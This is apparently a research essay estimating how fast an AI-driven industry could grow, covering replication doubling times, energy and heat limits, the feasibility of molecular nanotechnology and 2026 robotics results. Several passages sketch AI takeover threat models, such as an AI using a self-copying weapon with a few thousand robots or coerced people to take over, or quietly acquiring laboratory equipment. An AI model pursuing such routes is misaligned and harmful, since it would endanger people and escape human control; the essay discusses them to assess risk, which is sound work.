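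Smaller living things tend to multiply faster, but this gain has limits. According to Forethought, some bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. A rat is roughly 200,000 times as long as a bacterium, so if doubling time were proportional to length, a bacterium would double in about 18 seconds. No bacterium comes close to that speed. Much of the gain expected from shrinking is therefore lost by the time one reaches the size of a cell.

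Part of the explanation is that a cell has to copy its own machinery. Asimov Press's *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* identifies two limits on how fast cells divide: the size of the genome and the time needed to make ribosomes, the large complexes that build a cell's proteins. Simpler genomes and ribosomes might allow faster division. Complexity's *Chris Kempes on The Physical Constraints on Life & Evolution* describes a more general limit, set by the energy an organism needs to make or repair its parts. The physicists Mehta and Kondev estimate a minimum doubling time for chemical self-replicators from the fundamental constants of physics.

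Designed machines might outperform biology. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evolution can only make small changes to what already exists, and that it builds mostly from proteins, which are held in shape by weak forces. They also note that many strains of algae take ten to twenty hours to double, but a recently developed one takes just over two. The advantage of stronger materials is less clear. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* points out that some protein materials resist impact better than a large diamond crystal. Strength also does little for copying speed if each strong bond takes more time and energy to form.

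Forethought doubts that bacteria are a good guide to industry, because such simple organisms may be unable to work up to complex machines. It prefers fruit flies, which have brains, and treats rats as the conservative case. However, neither animal makes its own food. Fruit flies in a bottle double in number within days because someone has already grown the sugar and yeast they eat, whereas an independent industry has to refine its own metals and generate its own power. Algae are a fairer comparison in that respect, since they live on light and simple chemicals, but they use the energy only to grow.

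### What energy and heat allow

Forethought also reaches very short doubling times by extrapolating from how costs fall as production grows. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run about 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each, a billion times the 100,000 or so built so far. If past trends continued over that range, an initial doubling time of a year would fall to a few days in the cautious case and a few hours in the middle one.

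In the most aggressive case it falls below a second, so the trend can't hold all the way. The starting point is also too low, because there are already millions of industrial robot arms. If I start from 10 million machines, the same method gives about two weeks in the cautious case and just under two days in the middle one. One reader of the Forethought piece objected that a solar-powered factory must first collect the energy to build its copy, which sets a minimum time that may be longer than the piece estimates.

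Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* (2026) calculates a minimum doubling time for a solar power system that is as light as possible and only has to last a year. Its panels are plastic films weighing about 100 grams per square metre, and they return the energy spent on making them in a little over a day. Adding local wiring and equipment to convert the power raises this to 1.7 days. Including the factories that make the panels brings the minimum doubling time to 6.7 days, and the time it takes to build those factories raises it to about nine. A system with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre grid would need about 16 days.

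Thin machines can collect the energy needed to copy themselves much faster than thick ones. Binder's panels deliver about 40 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, and making a kilogram of polypropylene takes at least 16 megajoules. At that rate, a plastic sheet one millimetre thick would take about four days to collect the energy to replace itself. A film one micron thick (a thousandth of a millimetre) would take about six minutes. So sunlight alone doesn't rule out hourly doubling for a thin layer of microscopic machines.

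An economy has to do more than spread over land, though. Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but cannot generate electricity, hold a large structure together or move energy over long distances. Nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would be slowed by storage and transmission about as much as his solar grid, so it would still take weeks to double. If it could do all its work locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. His figures are minimum doubling times for energy production, and other industries might take longer. Someone who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought his analyses showed that an industrial explosion is possible but revealed very little about how likely it is.

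All the energy that machines use ends up as heat that the planet has to radiate into space, which limits how much they can use. DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses this limit, which Nachtrieb and Smith call the Kelvin Limit in their analysis of data-centre growth. Fusion and fossil fuels add new heat to the planet, while solar panels mostly redirect energy that would have warmed it anyway.

If fusion-powered machines released heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth, they would warm the planet about as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide. That much heat is around 100 times the present world energy supply, which would take fewer than seven doublings to reach, or under two months if supply doubled every week. Solar power could grow further, but today's supply would need only about 13 doublings to equal all the sunlight reaching Earth.

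These limits would end very fast growth within months, but they wouldn't protect people. An industry 100 times the size of today's would be far more than an AI would need to win a war, and an AI that didn't care about people might accept a hotter planet. Energy supply is a more useful constraint for people who want to keep control, because it affects how fast machines can multiply while there are still few of them.

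### Is there a sharp line between robots and nanobots?

The change from large robots to microscopic machines could be gradual. A factory scaled down to fit on a table would still cut, weld and assemble parts in familiar ways, and nobody would call its machines nanobots. But it might double several times as fast as a full-size factory, and its owner could hide it in a warehouse. The small machines would need no new chemistry, though they would probably still need computer chips from an enormous plant. Once there were enough of them, they could build larger machines.

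Engineered cells already do some manufacturing. Bacteria and yeast make insulin and other drugs in steel tanks, and an AI might design cells that make many more products. Yudkowsky and Soares say that very small machines might count as biotechnology, nanotechnology or something in between, depending on how closely they resemble existing life and whether they work only in water. That makes their view harder to refute, because engineered biology would remain an option even if Drexler's designs failed. It also means that evidence for one kind of machine isn't automatically evidence for another. Algae copy themselves using solar power, for example, but that doesn't show that anyone could make an alga that builds a power station.

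The amount of visible industry a machine needs matters more for human control than what the machine is called. Governments can inspect the supply chain of an insect-sized robot that depends on imported chips, but they have much less to inspect when the machine is a cell that grows on sugar, even if it is slower and clumsier than the machines described in *Nanosystems*.

### When would nanotechnology matter before robots are plentiful?

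Nanobots would start at a disadvantage to larger robots because the first one would be so small. A machine one micron across weighs about a trillionth of a gram. To match the weight of a billion robots of 100 kilograms each, the number of nanobots would have to double about 86 times. Starting with a gram of them would still require about 46 doublings. Weight is a crude measure of what machines can do, but with so many doublings needed, the time to catch up would depend heavily on how long each one takes.

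| Doubling time | Comparable case | Time from one machine | Time from one gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Yudkowsky and Soares's figure for Drexler's designs | under 4 days | 2 days |
| 1 day | A slow strain of algae | 12 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 1 week | Close to Binder's fastest solar systems | 20 months | 11 months |
| 6 weeks | Rats | 10 years | 5 years |

Suppose Binder's "few years" for robots means three. Nanobots starting from a single machine on the same day would have to double at least once every 13 days to reach that weight first. If laboratory work took two of the three years, they would have to double about every four days, which is near the fastest pace Binder can't rule out for a local nanotechnological economy. So molecular machines that do everything an economy does would reach that weight before robots only if they worked near the physical limits almost as soon as they existed,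 or if robots took much longer than Binder expects.

Nanotechnology would therefore be a shortcut only if chemistry permits general-purpose molecular machines and an AI can get from design to working copies with little experiment. The AI would also have to do this while robots are still scarce, and before slightly weaker systems have either taken over or given people comparable technology. Most of these conditions are more likely to hold if AI becomes very powerful suddenly, as Yudkowsky expects, than if it improves gradually, as Christiano expects. I think gradual progress is more likely, which would make nanotechnology a later stage of automated industry. But a long delay in robotics would weaken that conclusion even if AI progressed smoothly.

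A weapon that only had to copy itself and do harm wouldn't have to make chips or run a power grid, and all the copies together could weigh far less than a billion robots. An AI with only this weapon would have no one to maintain its computers after using it. If the AI also had a few thousand robots or coerced people, it might keep a small number of computers running while it built up the rest of its industry. It could then take over well before either robots or nanobots could replace the human workforce.

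## Can molecular machines of this kind be built?

A doubling time of an hour or a week matters only if someone can build the first machine. Nobody has done so, and scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone could. Living cells prove that molecular systems can copy themselves. It is much less clear that engineers could make something that copies itself and also builds computers and power plants to order.

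### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 that machines could build complex objects by positioning reactive molecules precisely. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he called such machines assemblers and predicted that they would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", a phrase that Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes. His *Nanosystems* (1992) presented the detailed engineering.

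In ordinary chemistry, a chemist mixes the ingredients and adjusts the conditions, and the molecules collide at random, in every orientation, until enough of them have reacted. Drexler's alternative, mechanosynthesis, uses a tool with a reactive fragment bonded to its tip. The tool moves to a chosen site and presses the fragment against it until a new bond forms. Tool design is largely a matter of choosing which bond breaks when the tool pulls back. If the fragment's bond to the tool breaks first, the fragment stays at the site. If the new bond breaks first, the fragment leaves with the tool. If the bonds under the site are weakest, the tool comes away with an extra atom.

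A full system would contain vast numbers of these tools, with conveyors to supply them and larger devices to join small parts into bigger ones. According to GiveWell, Drexler expected in *Nanosystems* that each device would carry out more than a million operations a second. He also expected a factory to assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), and a production system to be able to double its own equipment in the same time.

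Drexler has since moved away from free-moving assemblers. He now describes desktop factories that work from data files, as 3D printers do, and he told GiveWell that they could not make every possible object. He is also more certain of his analysis of the factories than of his earlier analysis of mobile assemblers. His work therefore gives less support to Yudkowsky's story, in which the machines move through the atmosphere, though a desktop factory under hostile control would still be dangerous.

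### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought assemblers were physically impossible. In a 2001 magazine article he described two problems, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. Many atoms take part in a reaction, and a machine that controlled each one would need more fingers than could fit around the site. The atoms would also stick to the fingers.

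Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes that letter and three more between the two men. Drexler wrote that his designs had no such fingers and didn't need them, any more than enzymes or ribosomes do. Smalley took this as a concession. He answered that enzymes work in water and that life's chemistry cannot make a silicon crystal, steel or copper. If Drexler wanted the precision of enzymes without the water, Smalley argued, he would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

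Drexler replied that the factories he meant would contain no enzymes or living cells. Machinery would do the work that solvents and random motion do in a flask. Because molecules would meet only where the machinery brought them together, most unwanted reactions would never start. He predicted that the machinery would perform millions of steps per second, as reliably as digital switches.

Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms have to move in a coordinated way that a simple push can't produce. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

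The objection about fingers was poor because Drexler had never proposed them. The short list is a much better objection. No principle of physics determines how long the list is, and only experiments can lengthen it.

*The future of nanotechnology*, a 2004 essay in Physics World, argues that rigid molecular machines break no law of physics but have to work against the conditions at that scale. Heat makes small parts shake constantly, so close tolerances are hard to keep, and surfaces tend to stick together. Cells avoid the difficulty by using soft molecules that exploit the shaking. The essay concludes that Drexler's approach is the least likely to succeed of those it considers, and that engineers will struggle to outdo organisms that evolution has already optimised for these conditions.

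Drexler had asked for an independent review, and the US National Research Council published one, *A Matter of Size* (2006), at the request of Congress. *A Matter of Size* pointed out that even if each step rarely fails, a product with enough parts will almost always contain a fault unless the process can correct mistakes. To make large objects, molecular machinery would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency.

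The committee found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, according to GiveWell, but it didn't trust them as a forecast. It wrote that the speeds, error rates and range of reactions "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended paying for experiments. That was fair in 2006, when very little experimental work had been done.

### What experimenters have done

Around 1990, researchers at IBM moved single xenon atoms across a nickel surface with a scanning tunnelling microscope. This instrument holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current that flows between them. The xenon atoms were weakly attached and stayed in place only in extreme cold. In the 1990s, a group at the University of Illinois used current from such a tip to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon, breaking strong bonds in the process. Australian researchers later used that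 method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal.

In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle set out to build with diamond because it seemed best suited to stiff machine parts. Nearly all the work of their Nanofactory Collaboration was theoretical. Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who had initially criticized the idea, led its only experimental team. His group spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images. Diamond is harder than the microscope's tip, so contact damages the tip, and researchers then have to move it to a metal sample for repair. The group then switched to silicon. In 2023, Moriarty said that nobody had yet assembled even a crude three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

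Freitas and Merkle are now among the researchers behind a series of experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. The company first solved the tip problem. Nobody knows exactly how the last few atoms of an ordinary microscope's tip are arranged, which is a serious handicap if the tip is supposed to be a chemical tool. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) swapped the roles of tip and surface. They move a flat-ended silicon crystal above a second silicon surface. Tall molecules stand on that surface, and each acts as both a microscope tip and a tool.

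Each of these molecules has a rigid cage for a body, three legs that attach to the surface, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. The researchers remove the cap with a voltage, which leaves the carbon highly reactive. They line the molecule up with a chosen atom, turn off the voltage and bring the two surfaces together. In the first tests, the tool pulled a selected hydrogen atom off the silicon in 27 of 28 attempts.

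In May 2026 the company showed that it could add atoms too. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the same kind of molecule to place carbon atoms two at a time on hydrogen-coated silicon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures…*, 2026). They first removed a pair of hydrogen atoms to make a reactive spot, then pressed the tool against it. Their largest pattern was an X of nine pairs (18 carbon atoms). They also attached new pairs to ones already in place, producing four-carbon chains that lasted for days.

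In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the same tool was much less predictable on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in just over half of the attempts and often tore out a silicon atom. The team then redesigned the tool to remove silicon every time and used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size.

| Operation | Team | Successes |
|---|---|---|
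| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | Barrera and colleagues | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | Cowie and colleagues | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | Cowie and colleagues | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | Cowie and colleagues | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the neighbouring pair too | Cowie and colleagues | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | Blue and colleagues | 107 of 197 (54%) |
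| Remove a silicon atom at 4 kelvin | Blue and colleagues | 63 of 63 (100%) |
| Remove a silicon atom at 77 kelvin | Blue and colleagues | 100 of 100 (100%) |

All the carbon work took place at 4 kelvin, or −269 °C. The silicon removal also worked at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Both processes need an ultra-high vacuum, because stray gas molecules would react with the exposed atoms. Cowie and colleagues don't report how fast they can build, but their procedure is slow. They lower the crystal in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of a carbon pair, and take an image after every step until something changes.

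*Mechanosynthesis*, an overview in a cryonics newsletter that is sympathetic to Drexler, concludes that the experiments give him substantial support. That seems right about the fingers, which it describes as a design problem that these tools have solved. The tools also worked in a vacuum, without enzymes or water. But Smalley's list is still very short. It consists of removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding pairs of carbon atoms. *Additive Mechanosynthesis of C2H Moieties on Si(100):H Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Rohe, 2026), presented at a conference in June, describes work on a slightly larger fragment. The fragment's two ends differ, so a builder would also have to control its orientation.

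The experiments also provide little evidence about shaking and sticking, because extreme cold stops most of the shaking and nothing the company has built has moving parts. CBN keeps its underlying data as intellectual property, which makes the results harder for other groups to check.

### From 18 atoms to a machine

A machine one micron across would contain about 50 billion atoms. A single microscope placing one pair of atoms a minute, which is surely faster than the present method, would take about 47,000 years to build it. One device working at Drexler's million operations a second would take seven hours.

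Parallel work could shorten the job, but it wouldn't help with errors. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that *n* steps in a row all succeed is

*pⁿ*

Four of the steps in the table produce a pair of four-atom chains, and all four should succeed in sequence about 70 per cent of the time. A hundred steps at 93 per cent would succeed about once in 1,400 tries. An even chance of placing 25 billion pairs without a mistake would require a failure rate no higher than about one in 36 billion. Removing silicon succeeded in all 163 attempts, but with so few attempts the true failure rate could still be nearly 2 per cent.

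A real machine could tolerate some errors. Ribosomes insert a wrong component about once in several thousand, and cells cope by breaking down faulty proteins and making new ones. Drexler's designs include spare parts for the same reason. Blue and colleagues have also shown a simple form of repair, in which they found an unwanted silicon atom left on the surface by one operation and removed it with another tool. But checking each atom by microscope takes far longer than placing it would in Drexler's factory, so fast production would need either much more reliable reactions or a much quicker way to find faults.

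Each tool molecule can place only one pair of carbon atoms, and the researchers then move on to a fresh one. Another obstacle is therefore that a factory would have to reload its tools automatically. To copy itself, it would also have to build the tools, along with the motors, controls and supply lines that CBN gets from ordinary industry. The experiments support the first step of Drexler's argument, but almost all of the later steps remain untested.

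### Could an AI design the machines by computation?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that most of the remaining work is intellectual, which would favour a superintelligence. If it could simulate molecules accurately enough, it could test millions of designs on a computer and build only the best.

The laws that govern atoms are well known, but they are hard to use. Electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation has to consider all of them together. Take a chain of *n* hydrogen atoms in the crudest description chemists use, which gives each atom one place for an electron of either spin. With half the electrons spinning each way, the number of possible arrangements is

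[*n*! ÷ ((*n*/2)!)²]²

This is 63,504 for 10 atoms, 34 billion for 20, and about 2 × 10²² for 40. Every extra atom makes the problem nearly four times as large, so even a very fast computer soon runs out of memory.

Chemists therefore use approximations. With the most popular, density functional theory, computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take about eight times as long. With the standard form of coupled cluster, a more accurate method, it grows with the seventh power, so twice as many atoms take 128 times as long and ten times as many take ten million times as long.

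An engineer doesn't need quantum calculations to simulate a whole machine. Cowie and colleagues used them only for the atoms near the reaction, and used a less computationally demanding method for the surroundings. An engineer could treat most of a machine as an ordinary solid, much as a bridge designer ignores individual atoms. The difficulty is at the reaction site, where a small error in the calculation can reverse the result.

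The company's own calculations show how easily that happens. To leave carbon on the silicon, the tool's carbon–germanium bond has to break before the new carbon–silicon bond. Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.200 electronvolts for the carbon–germanium bond and 5.139 for the carbon–silicon bond, a difference of about 1 per cent. On those numbers alone, the tool should have tended to take its carbon back, but it left the carbon in place more than nine times out of ten.

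Freitas and Merkle's group had a similar experience with simulations alone. In one study, a tool for placing carbon on diamond failed four times out of five, but in a later, more detailed simulation it worked every time. Nobody could test which result was right because the diamond experiments had stalled.

But a designer can avoid reactions whose outcomes are too close to predict. When Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would only remove silicon, they replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of the bond from 5.213 to 5.488 electronvolts. They expected this to favour removal, and it did in all 163 attempts. An AI could search for designs with similarly wide margins, and approximate calculations would be enough to find many of them. But such designs might not exist for every step of a useful machine.

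AI might also find ways to avoid the heavy computation. Researchers already train neural networks on accurate simulations of small systems, and the networks then predict the forces between atoms with far less computation. The best-known example of such a shortcut is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists had tried for decades to calculate those shapes from physics. AlphaFold learned to predict most of them from patterns in the data, without solving the quantum equations.

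That success depended on experiments, though. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. The trials in the table above total 739 and cover a handful of reactions on one material. A superintelligence would surely learn more from each trial than people do, but it could learn about untried reactions only through the same imperfect simulations.

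One view is that an AI could run the trials only at human speed, because people would have to order parts, prepare samples and work out what contaminated the last batch. Building a laboratory that runs without people would also require people and probably take years. The opposing view is that an AI could direct a large workforce and have a specialised laboratory ready in a year or two. A thousand microscopes, each running one trial an hour, would produce nearly 9 million results a year, about 12,000 times the total in the table.

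Such an enormous gain would make estimates based on the present pace of research unreliable. It would also require a thousand cryogenic microscopes, which an AI could hardly buy unnoticed. The experts GiveWell interviewed in 2015 thought a close observer of the field was extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous abilities, unless a government ran a secret crash programme. They were thinking of human researchers, so their confidence may not apply to a superintelligence, though it would still need the equipment.

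### Machines made of protein and DNA

Soft molecular machines already exist in every living thing. Muscles run on molecular motors, and ribosomes assemble proteins by following instructions copied from DNA. A bacterial ribosome has about 55 protein molecules and several strands of RNA, and under the right conditions these parts will assemble themselves in a test tube. The National Research Council committee noted that this self-assembly is only one part of a longer process, since other ribosomes had to make the proteins first. A cell can copy itself only as a whole.

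Drexler would start with soft machines. He described to GiveWell a sort of 3D printer made of biological molecules, which would work in liquid and position its parts to within about a nanometre. It would be too floppy to place small molecules precisely, but he hopes that such devices could build stiffer ones, which would build stiffer ones still. Yudkowsky has described a similar process, in which a superintelligence uses proteins to make its first generation of machines. Richard Jones, a physicist who has long criticised Drexler's designs, doubts that soft machines could ever build hard ones. Moriarty thinks the microscope route is more promising. Nobody has yet built anything hard with a designed soft machine.

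AI has had more success with proteins than with any other kind of molecular machine. Designers can now use software to generate candidate proteins that bind a chosen target, then make a batch and test them within weeks. Some of these proteins resemble nothing in nature. Designed enzymes exist too, but they are usually much slower than the best natural ones. Most of this work is medical. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a digest of research on molecular machines, reports the launch of Skape Bio, a company formed to commercialise small designed proteins that act on a large family of cell receptors.

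DNA is easier to build with because its strands pair by simple rules. In DNA origami, a long strand folds into a planned shape when shorter strands pull its parts together. Researchers have used the method to make containers, hinges and moving arms. The same digest lists two advances from mid-2026, rules for folding such shapes faster and with fewer failures and software for designing DNA structures about a micron across, roughly the size of a bacterium. Unlike a bacterium, a DNA structure cannot feed itself or make its own parts, and people have to supply every strand.

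Soft machines also suit automated laboratories better than the Ottawa experiments do. Software can choose a batch of designs while robots mix the liquids, grow the cells and measure the results, with hundreds of small samples on one plate. The software then uses the results to choose the next batch. These laboratories work well when the task is repetitive and a machine can measure success. People still stock the supplies, repair the robots and deal with experiments that fail in an unfamiliar way. Moriarty has suggested that machine learning could also help prepare the tips of scanning microscopes and position atoms, but each microscope would still work on one site at a time.

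Most soft machines need water and a narrow range of temperatures, and they can't carry large currents or survive inside a furnace. Smalley overstated the limits of enzymes when he said they work only in water. The National Research Council committee pointed to exceptions in photosynthesis and to enzymes that tolerate extreme heat and pressure. But he was right that biology doesn't make steel or computer chips, so an AI that relied on engineered cells would still need ordinary industry for its computers.

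### Forecasts and probabilities

Optimistic forecasts have a poor record. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to have factories on sale by 2030, with all the preparatory stages complete by 2023. In 2015 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who had worked with him on factory designs, told GiveWell that a dangerous or transformative version might be possible within a decade, given enough money and agreement on how to proceed. This was the most optimistic forecast GiveWell heard, but neither condition was met, so it was never tested.

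Sceptics have also been surprised. A computational physicist who questioned Moriarty and reviewed the field in 2023 found the diamond programme more or less dead, and took the failure to place even a single carbon pair as a sign of how hard the problem was. The physicist guessed that Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they ever came. Within three years the Ottawa team had placed hundreds of pairs, though on silicon rather than diamond.

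The same physicist gave a probability of at most 10 per cent that a self-copying factory made of diamond-like material is workable. Allowing any material, the physicist gave a probability above 95 per cent for something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria, but did not estimate how much more impressive it might be. A reader who expects superintelligence soon gave a probability of about 80 per cent that a diamond-like factory is possible in principle, and 95 per cent for a factory made of any material.

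The two nearly agree that something better than bacteria is possible, but they disagree about how soon it could exist. The reader gave a million cooperating superintelligences about a 50 per cent chance of building a very powerful nanofactory within a few years, and only a 5 per cent chance of making it from diamond-like material. The physicist thought a million of them could not do it in a year, because Earth doesn't have the laboratories. Both called their numbers guesses.

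The experiments since then make it somewhat more likely that hard molecular machines are possible. They give less support to the claim that an AI could build them quickly. Going from 18 atoms to the 50 billion in a micron-sized machine takes about 31 doublings. If the largest structure anyone could build doubled in size every six months, that would take nearly 16 years. An AI would have to double the size every month to get there in under three years, and the machine would also have to work. This is only a rough guide, because progress could come in jumps, especially once tools can make other tools, though nobody has yet made one that can.

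## How close are today's robots to doing manual work in general?

Robots are much further along than molecular machines. Some can already fold shirts, make espresso and sort car parts without a person controlling them. But they fail much more often when the task or the room is new, and few do paid work without close human support.

### From camera images to motion

Older industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed, so every part has to arrive in the same place. Newer ones often run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats these commands as a special kind of language that the model learns together with words and pictures.

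Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, released a model called π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it turns an instruction into movement:

1. Up to four cameras supply images, including one on each wrist. The model also receives frames from the previous few seconds and the current positions of the robot's joints.
2. A planning model turns a broad instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", into the next small step, such as opening the fridge door.
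3. An image generator can then draw what the cameras should show once that step has gone well. It makes a new picture when the step changes, or after four seconds.
4. The main model combines all this. A smaller network attached to it starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 motor commands, which cover one second of movement on most of the company's robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model replaces the rest with new ones based on fresh images.

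The model therefore corrects its course two or three times a second. A cup that is slipping keeps slipping while the computer works, so Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 to handle delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one model that plans and checks progress and another that moves the body. Together they can handle tasks that take several minutes and hundreds of decisions. Many humanoids use this two-model design, according to *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

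### Where the training data come from

Chatbots learned from text that people had already put online, but nobody had collected recordings of robot movements on a comparable scale. The standard way to record them is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the images and commands. A model then learns to predict the commands from the images. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes training on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement, which is about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

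Developers used to train robots only on good demonstrations. Physical Intelligence now also uses clumsy and failed attempts, and labels each one with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions specify top quality and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry folding. The model trained with labels kept improving as they added lower-quality data, which could harm performance when the labels were left out.

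Variety in the data also helped. The model did much worse on new tasks when the researchers removed the most varied fifth of the data than when they removed a random fifth.

Video of people at work is far more plentiful than teleoperation data, but it doesn't record motor commands. One approach is to use video to teach a model how scenes change as things move, then train it on a small amount of robot data. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) used only 20 teleoperated demonstrations per task after this kind of pretraining, and its model beat the earlier systems it was compared with.

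Simulation lets a robot practise thousands of times without breaking anything, but models that work in a simulator often go wrong in the real world. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the "reality gap".

Robots can also practise on real objects. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Physical Intelligence used this in 2025 to train separate specialist models for making espresso and folding laundry and boxes. It then trained a single general model, π0.7, on recordings of the specialists. π0.7 matched their success rates and was faster on difficult laundry and on boxes. In March 2026, the company also reported that a few hours of practice data could speed up precise tasks.

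All these methods are meant to relieve a shortage of data. Coefficient Giving reports that, according to the research group Epoch AI, the largest models for handling objects train on roughly 1 per cent of the computing power that leading models in other fields use. The chips for larger models already exist, so developers could scale up quickly if someone found a much cheaper source of data.

### What robots achieved in 2026

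π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks from its training data. When the task is new, or new to that type of robot, the rate falls to between 60 and 80 per cent. Ai and colleagues also tried it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had not trained in, with sequences of three to six instructions, and it did much better than two earlier models.

It is hard to know how new a task is to a robot. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a shorter account for the public, describes asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. The company had not collected demonstrations of this task, but after a long search it found two recordings of robots closing air fryers and some related data from another laboratory. With a single command, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the company could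 then train the planning model on those spoken instructions so the robot worked alone.

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google's newest action model in November. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives its success rates. The model succeeded 96 per cent of the time on a Mercedes-Benz production line. In tests of more than 200 tasks, success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, which most children can do, rose from 0 to 52 per cent. Success rose from 0 to 93 per cent at closing a toolbox lid and from 29 to 75 per cent at taking down a hanging cup.

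Academic tests show the same drop on unfamiliar work. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports that its model completed four-fifths of single tasks but under a third of new combinations on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. *WLA³* (2026) tested six tasks on a real robot after moving the objects and changing the lighting and background. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested a model called VLAct on short tasks with one arm.

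| Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks or surroundings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, real robots | often above 90% | 60–80% | Ai and colleagues |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, car production line | 96% | – | 凤凰网 |
| VLAct, short tasks | 92.5% | – | *Beyond Data Scaling* |
| WLA³, six real tasks | – | 81.9% | *WLA³* |
| World Dreamer, single simulated tasks | 80.8% | – | *World Dreamer v5-lite* |
| World Dreamer, combined simulated tasks | 60.0% | 30.6% | *World Dreamer v5-lite* |

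These figures are not comparable. π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence, averaged 66 per cent in the WLA³ tests after training on demonstrations of the same tasks. On MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark, it scored 20.5 per cent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Small samples add uncertainty. *Beyond Data Scaling* gave each task ten trials, and even ten successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of one in four.

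Even a robot with a high success rate can fail often. A robot that succeeds 96 per cent of the time and handles a part every 30 seconds would fail about every 12 minutes, or 38 times in an eight-hour shift. To fail only once per shift, it would need a success rate of 99.9 per cent. Long jobs are more likely to fail, because a job with 20 steps, each with a 96 per cent success rate, would succeed only 44 per cent of the time. A robot can do better if it notices a failure and tries again, and both Google and Physical Intelligence are working on this.

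Speed is harder to judge. The news report puts Google's new model 20 to 30 per cent ahead of its predecessor, and Physical Intelligence measures successes per hour against its own specialist models. Neither compares robots with a person working by hand, which would be necessary to estimate their physical capacity as a number of full-time workers. In July Parada conceded that Google's robots still had to get faster.

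### Demonstrations and paid work

A filmed demonstration shows that a robot can do something at least once, possibly after many failed takes. In some videos a hidden operator steers the robot, so they show what its body can do but give no evidence about its control model. Autonomous work for a paying customer is much better evidence, because the customer sees the failures too.

Robots now do some manual work commercially. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader in Utah scooping material into a dump truck as part of a commercial job, with no operator inside. It doesn't say whether anyone supervises remotely. Physical Intelligence also quotes a partner that uses robots to pack online orders at customers' sites and says they have become more reliable with each new generation of model.

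The delivery-robot company Robot.com had nearly 40 wheeled humanoids in commercial use with about a dozen customers in June, according to 凤凰网's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). One of them packs food orders at a golf course in New York. For now, the company mainly aims to make its customers' staff happier, and it expects labour savings later.

These numbers are small for an industry that attracts so much money. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion for a company that had no revenue. Investors are paying for what the models might do, so the valuation is weak evidence of what robots can do today.

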